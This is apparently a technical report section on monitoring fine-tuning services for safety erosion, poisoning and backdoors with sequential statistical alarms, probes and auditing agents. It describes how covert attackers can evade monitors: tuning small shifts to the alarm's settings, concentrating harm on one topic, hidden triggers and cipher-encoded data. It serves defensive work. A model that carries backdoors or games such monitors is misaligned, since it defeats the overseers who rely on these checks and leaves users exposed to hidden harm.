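An alarm that used only the standard questions would not have fired in any of the four cases, and under its null hypothesis that would have been correct. Harmful seafood recipes, like those in Qureshi's example, had a similar effect. When they made up a fifth of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a fishing trip 8.7% of the time, but never to the same question about a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA was no worse than the original model's.

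This kind of harm is easier to find than a secret trigger because the provider has the customer's data and can write test questions that resemble it. If the misalignment rate on such questions rises to 22.3%, a bet designed for a rise from 5% to 15% reaches a threshold of 200,000 after about 77 questions. The provider should run a separate bet on these questions, since mixing them with standard ones would dilute the rise.

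Random excerpts from the customer's data might also contain a planted trigger. If 1% of the examples contain it, the provider needs 299 tests, each built on a random example, to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. One bad answer among 299 would not set off an alarm based on the average rate of bad answers, so someone would have to look at the individual answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers in code-like contexts. A provider that responds to an alarm with extra safety training and then repeats the same tests may therefore silence the alarm without fixing the model. Reloading a checkpoint from before the damage is safer.

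### A test for poisoned data

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, propose a statistical test that compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. Their Conformal Separability Test applies to classifiers, which choose from a finite list of labels. It has three steps:

1. Train one model on the clean dataset D and another on the suspect dataset D′.
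2. For an input x and each possible label y, compute p_D(x, y), the share of examples that fit the clean model at least as badly as the pair (x, y) does, counting the pair itself. Compute p_D′(x, y) in the same way for the suspect model.
3. Flag x if no label is plausible under both datasets, that is, if max_y min[p_D(x, y), p_D′(x, y)] ≤ ε.

Suppose x is a photograph of a stop sign that contains an attacker's trigger. The clean model's set of plausible labels contains only "stop", and the poisoned model's set contains only "speed limit". The sets share no labels, so the test flags the photograph.

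The bound on false alarms comes from conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to a model's predictions. If an input and its true label are exchangeable with the examples in a dataset, the true label's p-value is at most ε with probability at most ε. The test can flag a harmless input only if the true label's p-value is that low under at least one of the two datasets. Esfandiari and colleagues bound the chance of this by 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% at ε = 5%. Their proof treats the two comparisons as independent, which is doubtful when both use the same input. Adding the two error probabilities avoids that assumption and gives a only slightly higher bound of 2ε, or 10%.

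The guarantee for catching poison depends on how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. They call an attack effective on an input if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean dataset and the only plausible label under the poisoned one. The sets of plausible labels under the two datasets then cannot overlap, so the test must flag the input. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover attacks that change the model's answer while leaving the true label somewhat plausible.

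Esfandiari and colleagues trained classifiers on two image datasets, CIFAR10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They tested 500 poisoned and 500 clean images at each level of poisoning. The table gives results for ε = 5%.

| Images | Training images poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
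| CIFAR10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

With 1% of the training images poisoned, the test worked very well. With 0.01% of the traffic signs poisoned, the attack succeeded on most images, but the test missed more than a quarter of all the images, so it probably missed some successful attacks. All the false-alarm rates were well below the 10% bound.

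A fine-tuning service would struggle to meet the assumptions. The provider seldom has a clean version of a customer's dataset, except when a returning customer adds examples to an approved dataset. Language models write free text, so a judge would have to reduce each answer to a few labels, such as "complies" and "refuses". The theorem covers attacks that alter existing examples but not attacks that add new ones. Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method only on images, and they don't know how much clean data it needs.

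The provider could hold back part of the suspect dataset and use it as the test's inputs x. If the data contain a trigger, some of those inputs probably will too, so the test, unlike ordinary prompting, could include the trigger without anyone having to guess it.

### An attacker who knows the false-alarm setting

An attacker who can't avoid changing the monitored statistic may try to change it very little. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study how long such an attacker can evade a CUSUM alarm by choosing the size of the shift based on the alarm's ARL.

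They model the running total of the observations as Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Before the change it has no trend. Afterwards it rises by δ per unit of time on average, where δ is the shift in standard deviations of a single observation. This model has exact formulas for a CUSUM with threshold h:

ARL = (2/δ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/δ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

The KL divergence for this shift is δ²/2. When h is large, eʰ dominates the first formula and h dominates the second, so the two formulas together give Lorden's log(ARL)/D. When δ is very small, h is also small and this approximation fails.

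Take an ARL of 10,000 and a shift of 0.01. Lorden's formula gives a delay of

9.21/0.00005 ≈ 184,000 observations.

This can't be right, because the best possible delay can't exceed the ARL. A rule that ignored the data and always gave an alarm at observation 10,000 would have the required ARL and a delay of at most 10,000. The exact formulas give h ≈ 0.86 and a delay of about 5,640, or 56% of the ARL.

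Lorden's formula implies that making false alarms rarer adds little detection delay if the shift stays fixed as the ARL grows. A covert attacker can instead reduce the shift as the ARL grows. If δ = 1/√ARL, the threshold h stays at 0.86 and the delay stays at 56% of the ARL, however large the ARL becomes. A provider that makes false alarms 100 times rarer then waits 100 times longer for a true alarm. If δ shrinks even faster, the delay approaches the ARL, which is the average wait for a false alarm.

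Ramtin and colleagues later proved similar results for separate, independent observations, with the KL divergence in place of δ²/2. They worked out the details for normal and exponential data, and their general condition also covers yes-or-no answers. The results hold in the limit as the shift approaches zero, but they are also useful for larger shifts. For a rise in compliance from 5% to 7% and an ARL of 10,000, the formulas give about 710 prompts, close to the result of the earlier, finer calculation.

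A smaller shift takes longer to detect but does less harm at each moment. Ramtin and colleagues define the total damage as the shift δ multiplied by the delay, and prove that this damage is greatest when δ is proportional to 1/√ARL. The maximum damage grows in proportion to √ARL. The next table applies their exact formulas to an ARL of 10,000. It also converts each shift to the running example, where the standard deviation of a single answer is about 0.22 at a compliance rate of 5%. The conversion is rough, especially in the last row.

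| Shift, δ | Equivalent compliance rate | Delay, exact formula | Delay, Lorden's formula | Extra harmful answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.02% | 9,370 | 18.4 million | 2 |
| 0.01 | 5.2% | 5,640 | 184,000 | 12 |
| 0.03 | 5.7% | 2,560 | 20,500 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 610 | 1,840 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 110 | 205 | 7 |

The attacker does not need to know the setting exactly. Any shift between 0.01 and 0.1 causes more than 70% of the greatest possible damage, so keeping the threshold secret would give the provider little protection.

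The theory also assumes that the attacker chooses one shift and holds it steady. This fits fine-tuning less well, because a customer who supplies data doesn't have that control over the model's behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, the compliance rate depended heavily on the amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some individual questions fell as the share of bad data rose. It would therefore be difficult for a customer to hit a target of 5.2%.

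The theory assumes that the provider's CUSUM is designed for the exact shift the attacker has chosen. A real provider would have to guess the shift, so its alarm would be slower.

The definition of damage fits fine-tuning worst of all. It adds up the shift over time, which suits a deployed system, where every moment of undetected interference does some harm. In a fine-tuning run only the released model matters, so a long detection delay does not in itself help the attacker.

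### How much harm can a small shift do?

For a run of fixed length, the provider can estimate how large a rise is likely to escape detection. The running example has 2,000 prompts and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Under Ramtin and colleagues' formulas, even a CUSUM designed for the exact rise would take about 2,000 prompts to detect a steady compliance rate of 6.6%. A model that complies at that rate from the first checkpoint would therefore escape detection in a good share of runs.

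One could reasonably argue that this is not worth worrying about. The model still refuses more than 93% of harmful requests and answers only 16 more per 1,000 than the provider agreed to tolerate. An attacker who wants a dependable source of dangerous answers has gained almost nothing, and raising the rate much further will set off the alarm. On this view, a covert attacker can avoid detection only by giving up most of the harm.

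But 16 in 1,000 is an average over the provider's prompts. If all the extra compliance falls on the one topic the attacker cares about, and that topic makes up one prompt in 60, the model can answer every request on it while the overall rate is only 6.6%. A separate bet on each topic would help a great deal, but only for topics the provider has thought of. Twelve harmful answers in a row would take the topic's bet past 200,000, since each one triples the money, and the topic would come up 12 times in about 720 prompts.

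A small increase in the rate of harmful answers also means many more of them when a model is widely used. If the model receives a million harmful requests, an increase of 1.6 percentage points means 16,000 more harmful answers.

A small shift spread evenly over the prompts seems tolerable in a short run, provided the limit was sensible. Equating harm with the shift in the monitored statistic is a larger problem. In Ramtin and colleagues' discrete-time theory, damage per observation increases with the KL divergence between the monitored distributions before and after the change, and it is zero when they are the same. A backdoor that ordinary prompts don't activate leaves the divergence at zero, so it does no damage by this definition, even though the model may do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

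A covert attacker who does more harm is more likely to be detected, but only if the harm affects the monitored statistic. If a backdoor's harm doesn't affect that statistic, any alarm is due to chance, however much harm the backdoor can do.

### What the provider can do in response

The false-alarm guarantee already requires fresh prompts that the customer never sees, but random prompts are very unlikely to contain an arbitrary trigger. Khilar's models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens or more, so a random pair of tokens would match a particular two-token phrase about once in 2.5 billion attempts.

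A provider can monitor several statistics at once with little added delay in detection. If it divides its false-alarm allowance among ten e-detectors, detecting a jump from 5% to 15% takes about 33 more prompts, and the statistics need not be independent. The benefit depends on whether an attacker who defeats one of them also defeats the others.

The evidence on that point is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors on a language model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based methods. All the baseline detectors did worse on this model. An attribution method, which measures how training examples influence an answer, still scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one about 99% of the time. Ten statistics computed from activations may therefore add less protection than two that work in different ways from each other.

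Khilar's statistic, which uses only the weights, identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in models with a few hundred million parameters. It failed completely against an attacker who knew the statistic, and the backdoor worked as well as before. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It compares the suspect model with a second model trained to match its activations on ordinary text, and looks for prompts to which the two respond differently. The paper argues that an attacker who knows about this defence can't suppress these differences without giving up the hidden behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different signals, but they show that success against ordinary backdoors is weak evidence about an attacker who has prepared for the test.

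A hosted fine-tuning service has an advantage over the auditors in these studies because it runs the training itself. Khilar's successful attacker controlled the training procedure, while a customer of the service supplies data and perhaps a few settings. Khilar also reviews cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs a model's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect. The service does not face that attacker either, but whether someone who can only supply data could plant an equally undetectable backdoor remains an open question.

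**A cap on total drift.** The provider could also limit how far the model may move from the original. Let the total variation distance between two models on a prompt be the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If its average over the test prompts is at most c, then

r(θ) − r(θ₀) ≤ c,

because complying is one such set. A cap of two percentage points therefore keeps the compliance rate within two points of the original model's. The guarantee covers any kind of bad answer, including ones that no judge would recognise, but only on prompts like those tested.

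A cap on how much the weights can change would apply to every input, including triggers. But it would be too crude, because the overall size of the weight change predicted danger poorly in Nghiem and colleagues' experiments. A customer's legitimate task may need a larger change than a backdoor does.

Comparison with the original model can also mislead. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a harmless model also learns to recognise a phrase that appears often in its training data. A method that finds the phrase may therefore have detected only the effects of fine-tuning, not a backdoor. Reference runs should include harmless data with distinctive phrases.

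A drift cap is most useful for customers who fine-tune the same model repeatedly. If each run is allowed to add two points to the previous run's compliance rate, ten runs could add 20. Measuring every run against the original model prevents this buildup.

### Probes for encoded training data

Some attackers encode their training data so that neither a person nor a content filter recognises it as harmful. The fine-tuned model learns to read the encoding and may answer encoded requests that it would refuse in plain English. Tests in plain English would miss this harm.

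*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a defence based on activations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on several ordinary datasets and several encoded harmful ones. They then trained a single linear probe on middle-layer activations pooled from all these models. The probe uses the activations at the last token of a request to estimate the probability that the request is harmful.

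The table shows how often each method classified encoded harmful requests correctly. The probe's training data included four of the encodings but not the other three.

| Method | Four familiar encodings | Three new encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard content filter | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Separate frontier model as judge | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own inputs | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
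| Probe on activations | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |

The probe also classified 99.6% to 100% of requests correctly for models fine-tuned on ordinary datasets not used in its training. Its success on new encodings suggests that the fine-tuned model represents harmful meaning similarly however the text is written. The probe needed varied training data. When the researchers trained it only on plain text, it had limited success with encoded requests, and adding a single family of encodings improved it greatly.

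They also looked for other directions in the activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After removing the direction the probe used, they fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. Each of the first 100 directions classified the requests perfectly, and accuracy stayed above chance until about the 300th. A provider could therefore use several probes that read different directions, for some protection if one fails.

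These results are strong for a method that needs little compute, but the researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about the probe. Training against a fixed probe can make its score meaningless, as happened with the models trained to lower a harmfulness score. A customer who supplies only data would find this harder to do, though.

The probe also runs only when people use the finished model, so it gives no alarm during fine-tuning. A provider could try to get a warning during fine-tuning by running the probe on a fixed sample of the customer's training examples at every checkpoint. The probe's score might rise as the model learns to read these examples, so there could be a change to detect even if the dataset were shuffled. The study did not test this use. The score has no natural safe limit, so the provider would need reference runs to set a threshold. A rise would justify a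 closer look, perhaps by an auditing agent, before anyone stopped the job.

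## Running alarms in a fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning providers already test for harm, but mostly before or after training. To run an alarm during training, a provider would need frequent checkpoints, a way to handle false alarms from thousands of jobs, and a plan for responding to alarms.

### What providers check today

When a customer starts a job, OpenAI first runs an automated screen on the training data, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, its guide to training models on graded answers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the rejection message, which gives two possible reasons: too many examples that violate OpenAI's policies, or an attempt to create outputs that would. The customer had run the same data through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing.

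OpenAI tests the model itself only after training ends. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this evaluation, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If the model misses the fixed pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed.

Job logs show that the policy evaluation starts after training finishes. One customer posted a log from February 2026 in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Training of GPT-4.1 mini began at 15:31. At 16:18 the log recorded checkpoints from steps 873 and 1,746, then the finished model, then the start of the policy evaluation. If the first half of the data had ruined the model, OpenAI would still have trained on the second half before testing it. A later log, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*,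 has the same sequence.

A third check happens when people use a model. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk and may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. It warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests and cuts off their access if they continue, usually after seven days. These rules weren't written specifically for fine-tuned models, and OpenAI currently restricts individual users mainly over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

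Microsoft also checks the data before training and the model afterwards. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a simulated conversation with the finished model, used to check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft stores only whether it judged the model deployable.

Microsoft comes closer to testing during a run. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer can pause a job while it is training an OpenAI model. Microsoft then evaluates the partly trained model for safety and, once the evaluation is complete, offers a checkpoint that the customer can deploy. This mid-run safety test happens only if the customer pauses the job. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) announced that Microsoft automatically evaluates every checkpoint in reinforcement fine-tuning,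 but these evaluations use the customer's own grader for the task and don't test safety. Microsoft also pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs automatically when their cost reaches $5,000.

Microsoft therefore has most of the parts of an alarm but uses them for other purposes. None of these guides describes a safety test that the provider itself starts at successive checkpoints.

### Which services remain, and who gets the checkpoints

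OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. It stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

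Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, with GPT-5 available by invitation. In February 2026, it extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). The service also covers four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b.

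Both companies create one checkpoint per epoch for the customer and keep the last three. That is too few for an alarm, and a one-epoch run produces only one checkpoint, the finished model. But the provider controls the training program and can save as many checkpoints as it wants for its own use. The February job made 1,746 updates in about 47 minutes, so 40 checkpoints would mean one every 44 updates, or about every 70 seconds. If the service uses LoRA, as Microsoft does, each checkpoint is small, so storage is not much of an obstacle. The provider could test each checkpoint on another machine while training continued, though the alarm would then lag slightly behind the run.

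### The arithmetic of 10,000 runs

Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 runs a month, of which 0.5%, or 50, are harmful. Its alarm detects 90% of harmful runs and sounds in 1% of safe ones. The provider will get 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms will be false.

If π is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm probability per run, the share of alarms that are true is about

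πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Share of runs that are harmful | True alarms, at 1% false alarms per run | True alarms, at 0.1% false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% |

A stricter alarm adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. In the running example, raising the threshold from 4,000 to 40,000 lowers the false-alarm chance from 1% to 0.1% and delays detection by less than one checkpoint. A larger problem is that the provider doesn't know π, so it can't tell which row of the table applies. It can at least estimate d by submitting its own harmful jobs and counting how many trigger the alarm.

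The 100 false alarms are also a worst case, which assumes that safe models comply with exactly 5% of harmful prompts, the most the limit allows. If they comply with 2% instead, even the wealth raised to the power 2.25 does not grow on average, so each run's chance of setting off the alarm is at most (40/4,000)^2.25, or about one in 30,000. Ten thousand such runs would usually produce no false alarms.

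False alarms due to chance therefore come from runs close to the limit. Other false alarms come from bad measurement, such as a judge that marks villains' dialogue as harmful, and correcting for the number of runs will not remove them.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

The provider may prefer to control the quality of its list of flagged runs directly. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of that list that is false:

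FDR = E[V / max(N, 1)],

where N is the number of flagged runs and V is the number of those that are safe.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that alarms with a finite average run length (ARL) cannot limit the false discovery rate (FDR). Such an alarm is certain to sound eventually, even if no run is harmful. If the provider then checks its list of flagged runs at the first alarm, every entry is false and the FDR is 100%, however long the alarm took to sound. They instead propose limiting the FDR to α times the expected monitoring time. If runs have at most H checkpoints, the provider can keep the FDR at or below a target q by setting α = q/H.

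Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies a standard correction for multiple tests, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, to e-detectors:

1. Keep a separate e-detector for each of the K runs.
2. Sort the current values from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr).
4. Flag the r runs with the largest values.

The evidence needed to raise an alarm decreases as more runs show signs of harm. A provider with 44 well-supported alarms can accept weaker evidence for a forty-fifth, because one false alarm would be only a small fraction of the total.

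The proof is short. Each false entry adds 1/N to the false share of the list. A flagged run has a detector value M of at least K/(αN), so 1/N is at most αM/K. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the safe runs' detectors. There are at most K of these, each with an expected value of at most H, which gives

FDR ≤ (α/K) × K × H = αH = q.

The runs don't have to be independent, but each detector must stay valid given everything the provider has learned from the other runs. The provider should therefore draw new prompts for each run, because if it reused prompts from an earlier run, it would already know which ones similar models tend to answer.

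For 10,000 runs of 40 checkpoints and an FDR of 10%, each run on a list of r runs must reach 4,000,000/r. A harmful run alone on the list must reach 4,000,000, which takes about 217 prompts after a jump from 5% to 15%, compared with 118 at the separate threshold of 4,000. If the list has 50 runs, each needs only 80,000, or about 160 prompts. Compared with using the separate threshold, the provider waits one or two checkpoints longer, but the expected false share is at most 10% instead of 69%.

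Dandapanthula and Ramdas found a similar drawback in simulations. They monitored 100 streams of random noise for 400 observations, with a 5% error target. In some simulations, 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation after the first 100 observations.

| Method | Chance of any alarm if nothing changes | Observations to flag 80% of changes, 10 streams | Observations to flag 80% of changes, 50 streams |
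|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alarms, no correction for 100 streams | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Same strict threshold for every stream | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |

The delay with e-d-BH was 38% longer than with separate alarms when 10 streams changed, but only 13% longer when 50 did. A fine-tuning service would probably have a much smaller share of harmful runs, so it would gain less from pooling the evidence.

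The timing of the report also matters. The same simulations tested an older method that controls the FDR at any date fixed in advance. But when nothing had changed and the user acted on the first alarm, that method produced a false list 91% of the time, compared with 3% for e-d-BH.

Jobs in a real service start and finish throughout the month. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open what happens when a user permanently removes flagged streams, but the proof can allow for pauses. The provider sets the maximum number of runs in advance, counts a run that has not started as zero, and freezes the evidence for a paused run. These steps do not raise a safe run's expected detector value above 40.

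The falling threshold is less useful when runs are spread over a month. A run that ends on the second day with evidence of 500,000 joins the list only when seven others have reached that level, and by then the customer may be using the model. Daily batches of about 330 runs would lower the threshold for a lone run to about 130,000, but the 10% limit would then apply to each day separately, and any alarm on a day without harmful runs is false. For most services, one strict threshold for every run may be easier to explain and nearly as good.

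### What to do when an alarm sounds

A provider's first response can be a larger test, which the customer never notices. If the evidence in a run reaches 400, a tenth of the threshold in the running example, the provider can test the next checkpoint on 200 prompts instead of 50. At most 10% of safe runs, or about 1,000 a month, would trigger the larger test. The additional 150,000 answers are less than 1% of the 20 million that the provider already generates for 10,000 runs.

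When the evidence reaches the alarm threshold, the provider pauses the job. A false alarm does no lasting damage, because the job can continue where it left off. In Microsoft's service, pausing also stops the charges, according to *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (NandiniMuralidharan, 2025).

During the pause, the provider can look for an earlier checkpoint to offer the customer. Three checkpoints, one per epoch, will often not go back far enough. Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, for example, were last safe at step 8 of 40. The provider should also retest the checkpoint it chooses on fresh prompts, because the good result that led it to choose that checkpoint may have been luck. A model that complies with 10% of harmful requests has a 62% chance of giving five or fewer harmful answers out of 50, which would look acceptable.

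If training resumes from an earlier checkpoint on the same examples, it will probably do the same damage, so someone has to find out what is wrong with the data. At five a day, the 145 alarms in the hypothetical service are few enough for people to examine them all, but each case may involve thousands of examples and a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions.

### Auditing agents

An AI agent can do much of that examination. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples, summarise the whole dataset, query both models, run Python code and test the models on 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger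 or translating them into a cipher.

The agent audited eight attacks and five benign fine-tuning jobs, 20 times each. The attacks included ciphers, a backdoor, insecure code, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. OpenAI's existing defences had stopped none of them. With every tool available and a score threshold of 9, the agent detected the attacks in 56.2% of audits, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected each attack at least once. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three examples, used it to ask the fine-tuned model for bomb-making instructions, and decoded the answer.

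The 1% false positive rate comes from 100 benign audits, so it represents a single false positive. The true rate could be as high as 5% even if the audits were independent, but they were repeated audits of only five jobs. When no false positives were allowed, detection fell to 6.2%. In a second design, one agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score. This design detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, although its agents could only read the data and query the models. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

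Some of the agent's "false positives" were real safety problems. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and the benign jobs also included training on Alpaca, which can erode safety by accident. Egler and colleagues counted such cases as errors because they wanted to find malicious customers, but these cases should count as correct detections when the alarm is meant to catch safety erosion.

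Egler and colleagues used an agent to audit finished models before deployment, but a provider could also run it on a paused checkpoint. If the agent's errors were unrelated to the alarm's, it would confirm about 25 of the 45 true alarms in the hypothetical service and one of the 100 false ones, so nearly all the confirmed alarms would be true. But if the provider released every model that the agent cleared, overall detection would fall from 90% to about 51%. The errors are probably related, though, because a borderline model can cause both the alarm and the agent to err.

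The provider should therefore use the audit to decide which cases people look at first, but a low score should not cancel an alarm. An agent can also find harm that the alarm can't, such as a backdoor or a cipher, so the provider has reason to audit some runs that never set off an alarm. The agent won't find everything, and it did worst with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up bad behaviour from number sequences written by a misaligned model. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the agent with misleading data, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

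### Who pays for a mistake

Microsoft does not charge for a training run if the data or the finished model fails its safety checks. Microsoft therefore bears the computing cost of false alarms, which gives it a reason to keep them rare. Stopping a harmful run early also saves it the cost of the remaining training. But an attacker whose run is rejected can try again for free. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven attempts will escape.

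Counting alarms per customer would help, but repeated alarms can have a shared cause other than bad intent. If false alarms are independent and occur in 1% of runs, an honest customer with 20 runs has an 18% chance of at least one and a 1.7% chance of two or more, which makes two alarms suspicious. If the judge consistently misclassifies the customer's subject, however, every run may set off the alarm, and additional alarms are not further evidence of bad intent.

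The customer loses time in any case, and faults in the check can add to the delay. In the February log, the policy evaluation hit an internal error, restarted twice, and failed at least about 40 minutes after training had ended. Other customers in the thread had the same problem with unrelated and apparently harmless datasets. A false-alarm probability calculated from the model's answers does not include such failures. A sequential alarm could handle them better than a single final test, because it can skip a checkpoint and continue, as long as the fault is unrelated to the answers.

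Statistical guarantees also don't ensure that false alarms are spread evenly across customers. Customers who fine-tune models for less common languages, violent fiction or teaching computer security are more likely to trigger them than customers who fine-tune models to sort complaints. A provider could keep its overall false alarm rate below 1% and still make the service useless for one of these groups. It should record, by type of task, how often human reviewers overturn an alarm.

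### What the customer can know

OpenAI and Microsoft both name the categories in which a model failed, and OpenAI suggests using this information to choose additional training data. This helps an honest customer, but training on that data can teach a model to pass the test without making it safe. For harmless applications, one participant in the February thread advised training with a system prompt (instructions placed before each conversation) so specific that other prompts were unlikely to trigger the trained behaviour. A test that leaves out this system prompt will then mostly measure the original model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' models likewise passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. The provider should therefore run some of its tests with the customer's system prompt.

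The provider can safely publish its tolerance and false-alarm probability, because an attacker who plans a small shift gains little from knowing the exact values. Honest customers need these values to understand what an alarm means. The provider can also tell the customer roughly when the damage began and which examples to inspect.

The provider must keep the test prompts secret so that nobody can train on them. It should also withhold the score at each checkpoint. A customer who sees 40 scores per run can learn which changes to the data lower them, while a single verdict reveals far less. Human reviewers can use the full record if the customer appeals.

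### When the base model changes

Every new base model needs some recalibration, but the amount depends on the alarm. An absolute limit of 5% carries over unchanged, as long as the new model starts below it and the judge still grades its answers correctly. If the limit is relative to the original model, the provider must measure the new model's starting rate. An alarm based on reference runs needs an entirely new set of runs. Activation monitors may fail completely until the provider recalibrates them, as happened to Nghiem and colleagues on a larger Qwen model.

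The evaluation can also change while the base model stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports running a GPT-4.1 mini job twice with the same data, seed and settings. The first model passed OpenAI's safety evaluation, but the second failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had made an update to prevent this, and that the customer could retry rejected jobs after a day or two.

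A provider can catch such problems by retraining on a fixed collection of harmless and harmful datasets whenever it changes the base model, the training method or the judge. It should use the same judge throughout each run, since switching judges mid-run could produce a jump that looks like damage. Until it has enough reference runs for a new model, it can rely on the tolerance alarm alone.

### Training outside the service

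An alarm constrains only customers who need the provider's computers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model with open weights and fine-tune it privately. Guo and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1 8B showed that 100 ordinary examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. Someone who wanted that result would have no reason to run an alarm and could ignore one that went off.

Hosting the same models on a monitored service changes little for such a person. If Microsoft stopped a job on Llama 3.3 70B, the customer could continue it elsewhere with the same data. The alarm offers more protection for models whose weights the developer keeps private, because the customer can't download them.

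Private trainers who want a safe model can still use an alarm. They have full access to the checkpoints, activations and data, and no reason to deceive themselves. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its clinical notes could run the same e-detector on its own machines and stop training before the model lost its refusals.
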